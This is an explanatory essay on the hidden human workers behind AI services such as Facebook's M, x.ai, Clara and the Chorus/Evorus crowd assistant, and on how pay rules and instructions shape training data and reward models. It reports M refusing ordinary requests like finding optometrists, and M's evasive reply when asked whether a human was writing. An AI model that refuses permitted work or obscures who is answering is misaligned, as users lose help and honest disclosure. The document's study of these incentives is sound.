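# Hidden human operators in AI services and whose preferences the systems learn

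## Who the hidden operators are and how their work becomes training data

Many services sold as artificial intelligence rely on paid people whom customers never see. These people write replies in a chatbot's name, check a program's drafts before they go out, decide which posts may stay online, or grade a chatbot's answers after the conversation. An old symbol of this arrangement is the Mechanical Turk, a chess-playing automaton that toured Europe and America from the late eighteenth century with a human player hidden inside. Amazon borrowed the name for its online marketplace of small tasks, where crowd workers, paid by the task, did work that software could not yet do. Language models can now do many of those tasks, and Amazon announced that the marketplace would close to new customers on July 30, 2026. Some of the demand for human judgment has shifted to specialized, better-paid work. According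 to The Straits Times' *AI and the new Mechanical Turk* (2026), Mercor, a company that recruits people to train AI, was offering US$80 to US$120 an hour for evaluators in finance and journalism.

Companies record what hidden operators do and can train the system on those records. The operators work under a pay rule, a set of instructions and usually a performance score, so a model that learns from their behaviour may pick up habits that suited the pay rule but did not help the person using the service. It is unclear how often this has happened or how anyone would know.

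### Four parties and three jobs

The end user is the person the service is meant to help or whose posts it judges. The service company offers the AI service and decides what the hidden workers, called operators, should do. A vendor, or outsourcing firm, often hires the operators on the company's behalf. For example, *Data Work in Egypt* (2026) explains that workers reach Microsoft's task platform, UHRS, through vendors such as Clickworker and Appen, which handle their registration, pay and support.

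A vendor worries chiefly that its client will leave, and it passes that pressure on to its workers. For *The poverty of ethical AI* (2023), Muldoon, Cant and colleagues interviewed 46 workers and managers at the East African offices of Sama, a vendor that labels data for AI companies. Most of the workers had contracts of one to three months. Software logged whether each of them was "productive", "idle" or "out of focus" (on some other website), and managers looked at attendance, time worked and accuracy. Workers said that renewal depended on their scores. One recalled managers telling people who complained of fatigue, "if the client pulls out you are out of a job". Sama made a number of changes after the researchers presented their first results, but its reporting structure is fairly typical. The operator answers to a team leader, who answers to the client, and the end user has no way to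 contact any of them.

Operators do three kinds of work, which differ in when the person steps in. Some reply live, as the staff behind Facebook's assistant M did, according to Gizmodo's *Facebook’s ‘M’ Messenger assistant was mostly just humans behind a keyboard*. As of May 2019, people also placed up to a quarter of the calls from Google Duplex, a program that telephones restaurants to book tables. Other operators approve a program's draft before the user sees it or, like Facebook's outsourced moderators, who are scored for accuracy, take down posts. Raters score or compare a chatbot's answers afterwards and never talk to the user. Cox (2026) describes such raters, contractors who read ChatGPT conversations, in *Inside ‘Project Lily’*.

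The Duplex figure appears in *The trainer, the verifier, the imitator* (Tubaro, Casilli and Coville, 2020), a study of French task workers. It sorts hidden labour in a similar way, into preparing data for an AI system, impersonating the system and verifying its output. One interviewee spent six months checking a voice assistant's French. She listened to recordings of 3 to 15 seconds, corrected the machine's transcript and tagged noises that might explain a mistake. Her corrections were then used to train the next version. Tubaro and colleagues stress that the categories blur in this way, since work that starts as standing in for the machine or checking it can end up as its training data.

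### Three routes from operator to model

*Imitation* is the most direct way to turn operators' work into training data. The company pairs each situation with what an operator wrote in it, then adjusts the model to make those words more probable in that situation. OpenAI did this in the first stage of building InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, hired about 40 contractors, had them write example answers, and trained GPT-3 on about 13,000 prompts. The procedure doesn't measure whether an answer helped anybody, so lazy and careful replies count equally as examples unless someone filters them first.

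*Learning from approval* uses operators' decisions rather than their prose. Each time an operator approves a draft or removes a post, the decision becomes a label, a recorded human judgment for a model to predict. The company can use these labels to train a classifier, a model that sorts items into categories such as allowed and forbidden, and let it make later decisions alone. Or it can keep the approved drafts and train the writing model to imitate them. If operators approve those drafts without checking them carefully, the writing model is trained to repeat its own mistakes.

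*Ratings* take the longest way round. A rater sees two answers to the same prompt, A and B, and picks one. From many such choices the company trains a reward model, which gives any answer a numerical score s. The standard formula, which statisticians call the Bradley-Terry model, ties scores to choices:

P(rater prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(s_A − s_B))

The right-hand side is the logistic function, and only the difference between the scores matters. If the scores are equal, the chance that the rater picks A is 50%. It rises to 73% if A leads by 1 point and 88% if A leads by 2. *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017), an early paper on the method, compares this to chess, where the difference between two players' Elo ratings predicts who will win. Fitting the reward model means finding the scores that make the recorded choices as probable as possible. The textbook *Reinforcement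 Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains the procedure in detail.

For InstructGPT, raters ranked between four and nine answers at a time, and a ranking of nine gave 36 pairs. OpenAI then had the chatbot produce new answers, scored them with a reward model trained on these pairs, and adjusted the chatbot towards higher scores, with a penalty for straying too far from the version trained to imitate human-written answers. No human looked at the individual answers in this last stage, which trained the chatbot towards whatever the raters tended to favour, for whatever reason.

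### What operators have reason to do

An operator can act in different ways on the same item. Write a for the action, m(a) for the result that the company measures, w for the pay that follows from the measurement and c(a) for the cost of the effort. A self-interested operator picks the a that makes

w(m(a)) − c(a)

as large as possible. The end user's benefit is some other function, u(a). If u depends on things that m leaves out, the action that is best for the operator can be a poor one for the user, and no malice or incompetence is needed to explain it.

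Suppose a travel assistant pays its operators 30 cents per reply, and a user in a wheelchair asks whether a hotel has step-free access. The operator has two possible replies and feels each minute of work as a cost of 3 cents. (All the numbers are invented.)

| | Copy a line from the hotel's website: "Yes, fully accessible" | Phone the hotel and learn that the lift is broken |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 1 minute | 6 minutes |
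| Pay | 30 cents | 30 cents |
| Cost of effort | 3 cents | 18 cents |
| Left for the operator | 27 cents | 12 cents |
| Worth to the user | Nothing, or a ruined trip | A great deal |

The operator copies the line. The incentive to do so is far stronger when more messages are waiting, because an hour of copying lines pays $18 and an hour of phone calls pays $3. Phoning costs the operator 15 cents, so if an auditor checks one reply in ten, the fine for a bad reply has to exceed $1.50, five times the pay for the reply, to make phoning worthwhile. If the auditor checks only tone and spelling, no fine is large enough to do this.

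The general version comes from *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991), by the economists Bengt Holmstrom and Paul Milgrom. A worker divides effort between several tasks, and the employer can measure only some of them. Pay is a fixed sum plus a rate α times the measured result. In their example, a building contractor puts effort t₁ into courtesy and attention to detail, and t₂ into finishing on time. Only timeliness can be measured. A unit of effort is equally burdensome to the contractor on either task, and the job is worthless to the homeowner if t₁ is zero.

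If α is above zero, effort on punctuality earns money and effort on detail earns none, so the contractor puts everything into punctuality and the homeowner gets nothing of value. If α is zero, the contractor still does some work, since Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that people work willingly up to a point, and has no reason to refuse to divide that work as the homeowner wishes. A fixed wage is therefore the best contract of this kind, even for a contractor who doesn't mind risk. This was surprising because earlier theory had explained weak incentives mainly by workers' dislike of uncertain pay.

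The result depends on how the two kinds of effort interact. If they support each other, rewarding the measured one also improves the unmeasured one. For example, an operator who has properly read a user's earlier messages may reply both faster and better, so a speed bonus would do some good. A crude metric is therefore a reason to look for distortion, but it is far from proof.

In the contractor story, the homeowner both pays for the work and lives in the house. In an AI service with hidden operators, the company pays and the end user gets the benefit or the harm, often with a vendor in between. The metric may miss what the company wants, and even a perfect metric can fail the user if the company wants something other than what the user needs. Ouyang and colleagues give an example of this second problem, a business that builds on OpenAI's models and wants people to spend as much time as possible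 on its platform.

Researchers have since applied this kind of theory to AI training itself. In *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025), the AI company writes the contract, the annotator chooses how well to work, and the company sees only a noisy pass or fail from either an expert's check or a test of the annotator's consistency. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) has a similar set-up. Both papers treat quality as a single quantity that the company wants more of, which keeps the mathematics manageable but leaves out the two-task problem. A consistency test, for instance, would not catch an operator who always copies the website line.

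### Why more labels do not cure it

Individual mistakes average out in a large enough body of data when people make them independently of one another. If nine people label the same item and each has an independent 20% chance of being wrong, the majority is wrong only when at least five of them err, which happens about 2% of the time.

The gain disappears if the labellers' errors are not independent. Suppose all nine are flawless on four questions in five, but the pay rule leads them all to the same wrong answer on the remaining fifth, the questions that need a phone call. Each labeller is wrong 20% of the time overall, and so is the majority. Even if the rule has a weaker effect, adding labellers makes a wrong majority more likely once each person's error rate on those questions exceeds 50%. At 60%, nine labellers produce a wrong majority 73% of the time, and ninety-nine produce one about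 98% of the time.

Reward models can tolerate some random rater error. Suppose careful raters pick the better of two answers 80% of the time, so the reward model scores it about 1.4 points higher. If three in ten raters click at random instead, the share drops to 71% and the lead to 0.9 points, but the better answer still scores higher. *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* allowed for such errors by assuming that raters have a constant chance of making a mistake, however obvious the choice. That correction does not remove a bias that raters share on some kind of question, because in the data it looks the same as a preference.

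In *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026), a contractor who had worked on models for several AI companies described choosing answers at random or deliberately picking the worst, and doubted that it mattered much with hundreds of others rating as well. That doubt is reasonable for one saboteur acting alone. The article is mainly about a more troubling practice, contractors having an AI do their work. OpenAI's projects can involve more than ten thousand contractors, and vendors have dismissed some of them for this. Mercor told Cox that it removes anyone it catches. Handing the job to a chatbot saves effort, so the model of pay minus effort would predict it. If many contractors use the same chatbot, their mistakes have a common source. Cox does not measure how far this has altered any model.

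Companies also have difficulty detecting errors that labellers share. They often judge labels by how well labellers agree with one another, and labellers agree very well when a pay rule pushes them all in the same direction.

### Four things a model may absorb

The phrase "the humans in the data" covers at least four possible sources of odd behavior in a trained system, and they need different remedies.

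AI services advertise that they learn the end user's preferences, but they usually learn them indirectly. InstructGPT's raters, for example, did not write the prompts they judged and had to infer what the writer wanted from the text alone.

An operator's own preferences affect the training data wherever the instructions leave room for judgment. InstructGPT's instructions left some, since the raters who produced its training data agreed with each other about 73% of the time. Most comparisons were labelled by only one person to save money, so the data rarely show where a second rater would have disagreed. To check whether the model had merely learned its raters' tastes, Ouyang and colleagues hired others who had produced no training data. These new raters preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 at about the same rate as the original raters. This is decent evidence that the model did not just learn personal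 quirks, but it cannot rule out preferences the two groups shared, and both came from the same vendors to do the same sort of paid work.

The company's instructions, and the corrections that enforce them, also shape the data. Fieldwork for *Between Subjectivity and Imposition* (2020) at two labelling vendors, one in Buenos Aires and one in Sofia, suggests that these instructions often override the operator's own view. People at both firms described quality as doing what the client expects. When a prospective client in Argentina let a team invent its own categories for vehicles at a petrol station, the team found the freedom uncomfortable and tried to guess what the client would like. With InstructGPT, OpenAI changed what counted as the better answer by changing its instructions to raters. During training it told them to put helpfulness to the user first, and for the final evaluations it told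 them to put truthfulness and harmlessness first.

The last influence is the operator metric, the number a company or vendor uses to decide operators' pay, ranking or dismissal. It can add replies to the training data that nobody wants. No traveller wants the copied line about the hotel, the operator may feel bad about sending it, and the rulebook may well forbid it, but operators send it because it improves their score on the metric. A common metric is average handling time, the mean time an operator spends on one conversation or item. It probably leads to short, generic replies and quick approvals.

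The four influences can produce the same behavior. A chatbot may be curt because its users like brevity, because its operators tend to write that way, because a style guide told them to, or because they were under time pressure. To tell these causes apart, someone has to change one and hold the others constant, for instance by giving two groups of operators the same instructions but different pay.

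### Two tests

Each case therefore raises two separate questions. The first is whether the operators' behaviour departed from what users needed. A pay rule alone shows only a motive. Better evidence comes from comparing what operators did, according to logs, leaked documents or their own accounts, with some independent sign of what users wanted. The second question is whether the departure affected a trained model. Useful evidence would be that the company trained on the records in question and that the resulting model shows the same fault. The most convincing evidence would be a second model, trained without those records, that lacks the fault.

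InstructGPT's habit of hedging may have come from the instructions given to its raters. When asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, the model replied that there was no way to predict the result accurately and listed factors such as the cannonball's density. Ouyang and colleagues had instructed raters to reward humility about what one can know. They suspected that raters therefore favoured answers that hedge, and that the reward model learned this preference. The raters' choices did train the model, but the link between the instruction and the hedging remains a suspicion because the researchers did not report training a version without the instruction.

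## Facebook M and the email-scheduling assistants

In August 2015 Facebook began testing M, an assistant in its Messenger app that took written requests for almost anything, such as booking a flight, buying film tickets or arguing with a cable company. Contractors whom Facebook called "M trainers" checked the software's work or did it themselves, and Facebook recorded what they did to train the software to gradually take over. When the company closed M in January 2018, people were reportedly still doing most of the work. Two start-ups of the same period, x.ai and Clara Labs, worked on assistants with a narrower task, arranging meetings by email.

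### How a request went through M

When a user wrote to M, software drafted a reply and a contractor read it before it went out, according to BuzzFeed News' *Facebook Is Shutting Down M, Its AI Concierge*. If the draft made sense, the contractor passed it on, which marked it as a good reply. If it didn't, the contractor wrote a new message, which gave the software a better reply to learn from. M therefore learned both from contractors' approval of its drafts and by imitating the replies they wrote.

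Trainers also did tasks that a drafted reply could not complete, such as making phone calls and looking things up. Facebook wanted the software to learn these procedures as well as the wording of replies. Quartz's *Facebook contractors are helping train a computer to do their jobs* quotes Alex Lebrun, who ran the AI team behind M: "Everything the trainers do, we record every step." In late 2015, David Marcus, the head of Messenger, said the software could draft most of an exchange with someone ordering flowers, though trainers still approved each message. Six weeks earlier, he said, it could not draft a good response to such a request.

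Big Medium's *Facebook’s perfect, impossible chatbot*, a commentary on a 2017 report in MIT Technology Review, gives another account of M, in which a person took over only when the algorithms could not work out what the user wanted. This would change the training record, because trainers who saw only those requests would never correct the mistakes the software made with high confidence, which trainers who read every draft would catch. Facebook may have relaxed its checks as M improved, or the two accounts may simplify the same process differently.

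M stayed small. Business Insider's *Facebook's new virtual assistant can do wonders* reported "a few dozen" trainers for a few hundred users in 2015. Most later accounts, including The Register's *Facebook gives its 007s license to kill M* (2018), put the test group at about 2,000 people, though one figure for April 2017 is 10,000. The software reportedly never handled more than about 30% of requests. That figure became public only after M closed, and it is unclear whether a request counted as automated if a trainer had approved the software's draft.

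### Why M was so expensive

Facebook needed far more than 30%. In 2015 M had about ten users per trainer. Marcus expected to employ thousands of trainers eventually, but Messenger had 700 million users. With 5,000 trainers, each would have to serve 140,000 people.

If software takes over a share s of the work, each trainer can serve 1 / (1 − s) times as many users. At 30%, that is about fourteen users instead of ten. To get from ten to 140,000, the software would have to do 99.99% of the work. The early testers probably used M much more than ordinary people would, and some of the trainers were needed only because M answered at all hours. But even if adjusting for these factors raised the starting figure from ten users per trainer to 1,000, the software would still have to do more than 99% of the work.

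Facebook also underestimated how much training data it needed. Its AI researchers first thought that M would need tens of thousands of queries before it could book a restaurant without human help. A person with knowledge of the planning told The Information that the estimate later grew to many millions (*Behind Facebook's Messenger Missteps*, 2016). In *Should I make a chatbot or a better FAQ?* (2016), the statistician Jeff Leek gave a recipe for building an AI start-up that began with convincing or paying people "to be your training set", and M followed it openly.

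A small test group could not supply millions of examples. If each of 2,000 users had asked M for a restaurant once a week, a generous assumption, Facebook would have collected 104,000 requests a year and needed 48 years to reach five million. Admitting more users would have sped this up, but at 30% automation every new user needed almost as much staff time as the last.

Facebook could have paid trainers to handle any one type of task. If a booking took a trainer ten minutes at $15 an hour (both numbers are invented), five million bookings would cost $12.5 million. The larger problem was that M had no fixed list of tasks. People asked it for songs, drawings and piñatas, and a BuzzFeed reporter had it send parrots to a rival news organization. Most such requests are too rare to produce even a thousand examples. Lebrun's answer in 2015 was that the AI would learn to do whatever became frequent.

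Users reportedly tried harder requests once M had managed an easy one, which could keep the automated share of requests flat even as the software improved. For example, if half of all requests are easy and the software completes 60% of those and none of the others, it handles 30% overall. If it improves to 90% of the easy requests while they shrink to a third of the total, it still handles 30%.

Oren Etzioni, then head of the Allen Institute for AI, had predicted something like this in late 2015. He thought M's method was sensible and would work for a growing subset of tasks, but he expected Facebook to still have nothing on par with a real concierge a year later. He was right. In 2017 M's leader, Laurent Landowski, told MIT Technology Review that the team sometimes guessed three or five years, "But maybe it’s 10 years or more."

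Facebook did not say publicly why it shut M down. In a statement to CNNMoney for *Facebook to shut down M, its personal assistant* (2018), it said it had launched M to learn what people needed from an assistant and had "learned a lot". Gizmodo's *Facebook’s Virtual Assistant M* attributes the small size of the test to cost. Cost was probably the main reason for the closure too, given the numbers and the plan to make M free for users.

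### Where M's manner came from

Luckerson (2015), in *Here's how Facebook's new digital assistant works in the real world*, called M "chirpy" and thought this was probably because Facebook had hired customer-service representatives to help run it. This guess rests on a few exchanges that another reporter had published, but it is a rare contemporary attempt to trace a trait of an AI assistant to the people behind it.

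The guess does not fit easily with Facebook's instructions to its trainers. They were not supposed to behave differently from a computer, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Meet M, Facebook's new personal assistant*. But Luckerson found the software assistants of the day, Siri and Google Now, robotic compared with M. Either the instruction did not cover tone, or trainers followed it loosely, or Facebook wanted its computer to sound friendly. Quartz noticed other human traces in M's conversations. M understood vague hints, connected one request with another and sometimes paused long enough to suggest that a person was replying.

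The chirpiness could have come from any of three places.

- **The users.** Testers may have liked cheerful replies, and trainers may have noticed and adapted. To check this, Facebook would have had to give some users a drier M and compare their reactions, and it published no such test.
- **The operators.** People who have worked in customer service tend to write like that without anyone telling them to. Lebrun described the job as a blend of customer-service representative and "AI jockey", which makes Luckerson's guess more plausible.
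- **The company.** Facebook may have prescribed a voice for M, as companies often do for their support staff. The trainers' style guide would settle this, but it is not public.

M's approval step could entrench a habit, whatever its origin. If the software learned a cheerful style from trainers' messages, it would draft cheerful replies. Other trainers would approve these because they answered the question, but each approval would also count in favor of the style. After a while the record would contain thousands of approvals of a tone that perhaps nobody chose.

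Facebook's choice of testers made it harder to tell whose preferences M was learning. AppleInsider's *Facebook launches 'M' virtual assistant driven by both human and artificial intelligence* reported that Facebook first limited M to the San Francisco Bay Area so that trainers and users would have things in common. This made sense for the service, because a trainer who knows the local restaurants gives better advice. But when trainers and users share a background, a trainer's taste looks just like a user's preference in the data. The difference would appear only when the trained system reached people elsewhere, and M never reached that stage.

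The company's influence is much easier to see in what M refused to do. M would not direct a user to an abortion clinic or even look up optometrists on Yelp. Marcus explained that a company of Facebook's size had to be more careful than a start-up. The user plainly wanted an optometrist, and a trainer could have found one in a minute. Software trained to imitate the trainers' replies would learn to refuse because of company policy, whatever the trainers thought of it.

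Facebook also had a commercial interest in M's choices. Marcus suggested that if many users asked M to call cable companies, those companies might want a presence in Messenger, and such partnerships were one way for M to make money. M could also spend the user's money, which Smith (2015), in *Facebook's digital assistant blends AI with customer service staff*, called the logical conclusion of recommending something. A florist would therefore have had good reason to pay to be M's choice. There is no evidence that Facebook steered its trainers towards partners, but if it had, the software would have learned from those purchases to favor them.

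It is uncertain whether any of this reached a trained system that outlived M. Facebook kept a feature called M suggestions, which offers to share your location when a friend asks where you are, or proposes a short pre-written reply. BuzzFeed News calls the feature "M-trained". Facebook described it as "powered by our learnings from this experiment", which could mean that engineers trained it on the trainers' records or just that the product team had found out what people wanted. Either way, the feature produces so little text that there is almost no way to tell whether the trainers' manner survived.

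### Scheduling assistants and a narrower job

x.ai (no relation to Elon Musk's xAI) offered assistants named Amy and Andrew Ingram, who corresponded by email to find a time for a meeting. In 2016 Ellen Huet of Bloomberg reported on the people behind them. Gizmodo's *X.ai’s Virtual Assistants Were Just Real People*, which mentions a 24-year-old who spoke to Bloomberg, puts a human behind every email. In its account people answered the messages, scheduled the meetings and even ordered food, while the AI was "barely doing anything".

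The company described a much smaller role for its staff. Liying Wang, its vice president of AI training, told Mulay in *What's in a role* that software first tried to interpret each email. When its confidence was low, it sent a trainer a small labelling task, and the label was used in training so that the software could handle similar phrases alone. Wang said that people never decided how Amy would respond and took no part in the actual scheduling. Mulay was unlikely to challenge her on this, because Mulay worked for Lerer Hippeau, an investor in x.ai, and the interview ended with a link to job openings.

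A former trainer supports part of what she said. HireArt, the vendor that employed him, published an interview with him in 2024. He searched text for anything related to time and tagged it with x.ai's tools, and he remembered "a lot of highlighting". But he was surprised by how much the trainers supervised Amy's output, and he said that in 2017 the AI relied on them to make sure its response was correct. He worked from 3 pm to 11 pm, and another team worked from 11 pm to 7 am.

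Both accounts can be true. Suppose a guest writes, "Thursday is bad, but the week after would be fine." If a trainer tags Thursday as the proposed day, Amy will confirm the wrong day, even though the trainer never edited the reply. The trainer determines how the software interprets the email, and the software writes Amy's reply from that interpretation. Gizmodo's version goes further than either account because it includes ordering food, which was not part of the job that Wang and the trainer describe. Trainers may have done more in 2016 than they did later, though.

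This division of labour leaves less room for an operator's personality. A trainer who highlights dates cannot make Amy chirpy or curt. Most of the labels also have a right answer, which another trainer can check. The exceptions are phrases such as "next Friday", which people use for different days. Wang wrote the guidelines for trainers, and if a guideline assigns such a phrase one meaning, every trainer will label it that way and the software will learn to apply that meaning even to guests who intend another.

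Clara Labs handled doubtful cases differently. In 2018 its assistant, Clara, passed whatever the software could not answer to people working from home, according to *Decoding Clara*, a sponsored post (Scott, 2018). The company's chief executive, Maran Nelson, also said that if Clara was unsure what kind of appointment someone wanted, the company might send an email asking, for example, whether it was a coffee meeting. Asking the end user is cheaper than having an operator guess, and a company that trains on the answer learns what the user actually wanted. But an assistant that keeps asking questions saves its user less time.

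*Calendar.help* (Cranshaw, Elwany and colleagues, 2017) describes a fuller design for the same job, developed by Microsoft's researchers. They broke common scheduling situations into fixed sequences of very small tasks. Software did each task when it could, and a person did it otherwise. Unusual situations went to a trained human assistant, who handled the whole request without a script. The team scheduled thousands of meetings this way during a year of real use. Under this design, software takes over only the steps that recur often enough to learn, and people keep handling rare requests, which made up most of the work for M's trainers.

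A narrow task also makes human help easier to fund. Clara now costs $80 a month for 30 meetings, or about $2.67 each, according to Clara Labs. At $15 an hour, that would pay for nearly eleven minutes of an operator's time per meeting, before any other costs. A service with human help could cover its costs at that price if most meetings needed only a few minutes of an operator's time, whereas M's users paid nothing and could request tasks that took hours.

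Clara Labs no longer advertises human help. On its current sign-up page, *Your wait is over*, the company promises that nobody there reads users' emails, "Not a reviewer, not a contractor." It also advertises more than a million meetings over more than ten years, including the years when remote workers handled the difficult ones. It is unclear whether those workers' decisions helped train the current system.

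The promise of privacy addresses a real complaint about the older method. The former x.ai trainer recalled people emailing Amy things they did not think a human would ever read. Those users had an interest in knowing who was reading their emails, but they could not act on it. M was only slightly more open. When users asked whether they were talking to a person, M's stock reply was that it was an AI trained by humans, which left unclear whether a human was writing to them at that moment.

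### What the trainers were paid to do well

Facebook did not publish M's operator metrics, and it is not known whether trainers had speed targets, whether managers ranked them by user satisfaction, or what could get them dismissed. Marcus called the trainers' tools Facebook's "secret sauce", and by 2017 the company would not tell MIT Technology Review how many trainers it had. M is therefore poor evidence that operators' interests diverged from users', though it is good evidence of how such a system works and what it costs.

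The known facts suggest that trainers had two opposing motives. Approving a draft took seconds and writing a new message took longer, so a trainer with a queue of requests had a reason to approve anything good enough. Lebrun said that trainers were happy when the AI did something well because it meant less work for them. But Quartz compared the job to training a younger, cheaper replacement. A trainer who took that view had a reason to keep rewriting drafts that were already fine, which would make the software seem to need more help than it did and delay automation.

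Neither motive necessarily had much effect. Lebrun told WIRED in 2015 that Facebook planned to keep using human trainers for years, as Quartz reported, and in January 2018 the company said it would offer the contractors other roles. A trainer who expected to stay employed had little to gain from sabotage. To find out whether trainers approved drafts too readily, someone would need to have the users, or reviewers with plenty of time, judge a sample of the approved drafts again. Comparing the results for busy and quiet shifts would then show whether workload had lowered the trainers' standards.

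x.ai is only a little better documented. Wang said that she had designed quality controls and feedback for the trainers, but not how these affected anyone's pay or job. The former trainer described the hours and the routine, and did not mention a quota. The designers of Chorus, an assistant run by crowd workers, did publish their pay rules.

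## Chorus and Evorus, research assistants run by crowd workers

Chorus was a chat assistant that people could ask about anything, from gift ideas to airline baggage rules. A small group of crowd workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk wrote its replies. Each worker could propose a reply or vote for someone else's, and the user saw only the replies that won enough votes, all under one name. University researchers tested Chorus in the lab in 2013 and opened it to the public in May 2016. In March 2017 they added Evorus, software that learned from the workers' votes and took over some of their work. *On Automating Conversations* (Huang, 2019) reports that more than 420 people used the assistant over two years.

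Facebook did not publish M's pay rules. The researchers behind Chorus published most of theirs, along with the rules by which the software learned, so readers can partly trace how rewards affected the training data.

### What workers earned points for

Lasecki, Wesley and colleagues warned in *Chorus* (2013) that paying workers for every reply and vote would bring in many poor replies, so their lab version paid mainly for success. Any action in the interface earned 20 points, voting for a reply that the group went on to accept earned 1,000, and writing such a reply earned 3,000, with 1,000 points worth one cent. A worker's second and third contributions in response to the same user message earned less than the first, and nobody could make a fourth until the user wrote again.

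Under these rules, the group fully addressed about 93% of users' questions in tests with 12 users. When a single worker ran the assistant instead, a third of the sessions failed, in a few cases perhaps because the worker did the minimum and left.

The public version also used points, which the researchers converted into bonuses on top of a base payment of 20 cents. Workers earned points for proposing a message, voting, having a message accepted, and recording a fact on a shared notes board that the user did not see. They also earned points for waiting, because the researchers wanted them to stay while the user was away. A worker needed a minimum number of points to submit the task, and once two workers had submitted it, the session closed for everyone. The average session cost $5.05, including about $2.25 for bonuses and Amazon's fee on them.

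The researchers did not publish the points awarded for waiting or for facts, but the equations for Evorus include three other values: 100 for an upvote, 500 more if the group accepts the message, and 1,000 for writing an accepted message. If these values are typical of the public version, it rewarded indiscriminate voting more than the lab version had. A vote for a message that was not accepted earned 2% as much as a vote for an accepted one in the lab, and 17% as much in Evorus. The description of the public scheme also doesn't mention the shrinking rewards or the limit of three contributions, so the public version may not have kept them.

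### The first month

*Is there anything else I can help you with?* (Huang, Lasecki and colleagues, 2017) describes the first month of public use, in which 59 volunteers held 320 sessions over Google Hangouts. The average session lasted about eleven minutes and included 7.82 messages from the user and 18.22 from the crowd, or 2.3 crowd messages for each user message. Voting held back about one in ten proposed messages, compared with nearly one in three in the lab, where a message needed a majority.

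The imbalance does not prove that workers were padding the conversation. Several people were typing at once, often in short bursts, and a good answer might take three messages. But some of the extra messages were unwanted. Workers asked "anything else?" so often that the researchers put the question in the title of their paper. One user, asking what to eat after dental surgery, replied "Why keep asking?" after getting the question twice in a few minutes.

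Workers also tried to restart conversations that seemed to be over. When a user chose a show from the crowd's suggestions and said thanks, a worker asked whether the user needed any food on the way out. Another user said there were no more questions, and the crowd answered that typing EXIT would confirm this and typing CATS would bring funny cat jokes. (The user typed CATS.)

Some workers pried for personal information. One pressed a user for their real name, falsely claiming that Chorus had to verify it. Another asked what a user's PhD was about, and the user ignored the question. Huang and colleagues think most of these workers meant well.

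A few spammers kept proposing vague replies such as "yeah" or "Sure you can", and other workers rejected at least 40% of what they wrote. Other spammers voted for almost everything, and Huang and colleagues blame them for most of the sudden floods of messages that users received. On the notes board, one worker posted the letter "a" 50 times and "d" 30 times.

### Uncertainty or pay

Huang and colleagues attribute the repeated questions to workers' uncertainty about whether a user was finished. Users did not know that their chat was divided into sessions, and many stopped replying when they had what they wanted. Workers had to guess what the silence meant, and each had a different standard, so several might ask in turn. This explanation is plausible, since people in service jobs often ask "anything else?" and the user with the dental surgery did have another question the first time.

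The pay rule gave workers a second reason to keep the user talking. "Anything else?" takes two seconds to type and fits almost any conversation, and other workers had little reason to vote it down, so it was probably the easiest way to earn the reward for an accepted message. Workers still short of the minimum had even more reason to prolong the conversation. Uncertainty also doesn't explain the cat jokes well, since that user had just said no.

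But the pay rule did not push everyone towards longer conversations. Waiting also earned points, so a worker who needed a few more could simply wait. A worker who already had enough could often earn more by leaving for other work, and several workers complained to the researchers about having to wait too long. A worker who wanted to leave might ask "anything else?" in the hope of hearing "no". Later evidence supports this motive. *A Crowd-Powered Conversational Assistant That Automates Itself Over Time* (Huang, 2018) reports a survey of 101 workers about the page where they waited until they were needed in a conversation. Of four possible complaints, they agreed most strongly that waiting paid too little, and 79% said they usually did other tasks on the marketplace while they waited.

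The two explanations also overlap. Workers cared when a conversation ended largely because Mechanical Turk pays by the task and each task has to end, whereas a salaried receptionist can leave a silent customer alone.

No experiment tested whether workers asked because they were uncertain or because of the pay. In a random half of the sessions, the researchers could have stopped awarding points for messages sent after the user said thanks. Their logs might also show whether workers just short of the minimum asked more often than workers just past it.

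Huang and colleagues changed the points scheme later in 2016, but they made other changes at the same time, so the effect of the new points is unclear. They recruited fewer workers per conversation, and when a session closed, workers without enough points went back to the waiting page instead of having their task submitted automatically. Huang and colleagues report that the average cost of a session fell from $5.05 to $2.29 and that the time to the first reply rose from 72 seconds to 110. They do not report how often workers asked "anything else?" after the changes. In the summer of 2017, when the crowd ran the system without automation, workers sent 12.98 messages per conversation and the user sent 8.73, a ratio of 1.5, down from 2.3. The ratio may have fallen because the new points reduced the padding, or because five workers type less than ten.

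The notes board is better evidence that the points themselves changed behaviour. Workers earned points for recording a fact there, without needing anyone's approval. The user could not see the board, so uncertainty about what the user wanted cannot explain the eighty single letters entered there. Mischief might explain them, though points are the simpler explanation. The prying is the hardest behaviour to connect with pay, and curiosity explains it well enough.

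### How many votes a message needed

Huang, Chang and Bigham (2018), in *Evorus*, give the rule for sending a message to the user:

upvotes − 0.5 × downvotes ≥ 0.4 × active workers

The active workers are those present when someone proposes the message, up to five. Proposers automatically upvote their own messages. The researchers gave downvotes half weight so that users would get more replies.

| Active workers | Score needed | If nobody objects | If somebody objects |
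|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.8 | The proposer's own vote is enough | Too late, the message has gone |
| 3 | 1.2 | Two upvotes are enough | Two upvotes against one downvote score 1.5, and the message goes out |
| 5 | 2.0 | Two upvotes are enough | Two against one score 1.5 and fail, but three against two score 2.0 and pass |

Voting has no effect when only two workers are active, because a message needs only its author's approval. Fewer than three workers were active for 22% of the crowd's messages. With three workers, one who spots a mistake cannot outvote the other two.

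With five active workers, two quick ones can send a message before the other three have read it. (The dissertation's formula has "greater than" where its text has "greater than or equal to". Under the formula, a message with five active workers would need three upvotes if nobody objected, and three upvotes against two downvotes would not be enough. The cases with two and three workers would not change.) A threshold below one half also allows the group to send contradictory answers. In 2016, a user who asked who should be the Democratic nominee for president received "Bernie Sanders, obviously" and, moments later, "Hillary Clinton".

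As soon as one message passed, the system removed every other proposal from the workers' screens. This kept out replies that no longer fitted the conversation, but it also favoured speed. A worker might spend several minutes researching an answer and lose it because someone else had sent a quick one. The researchers therefore added a box that saved each worker's last five proposals so that workers could resend them.

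### How Evorus learned from the workers

Evorus could automate the work by choosing a chatbot to propose a reply, reusing a reply from an old conversation, or casting a vote itself. The chatbots' proposals still needed workers' approval.

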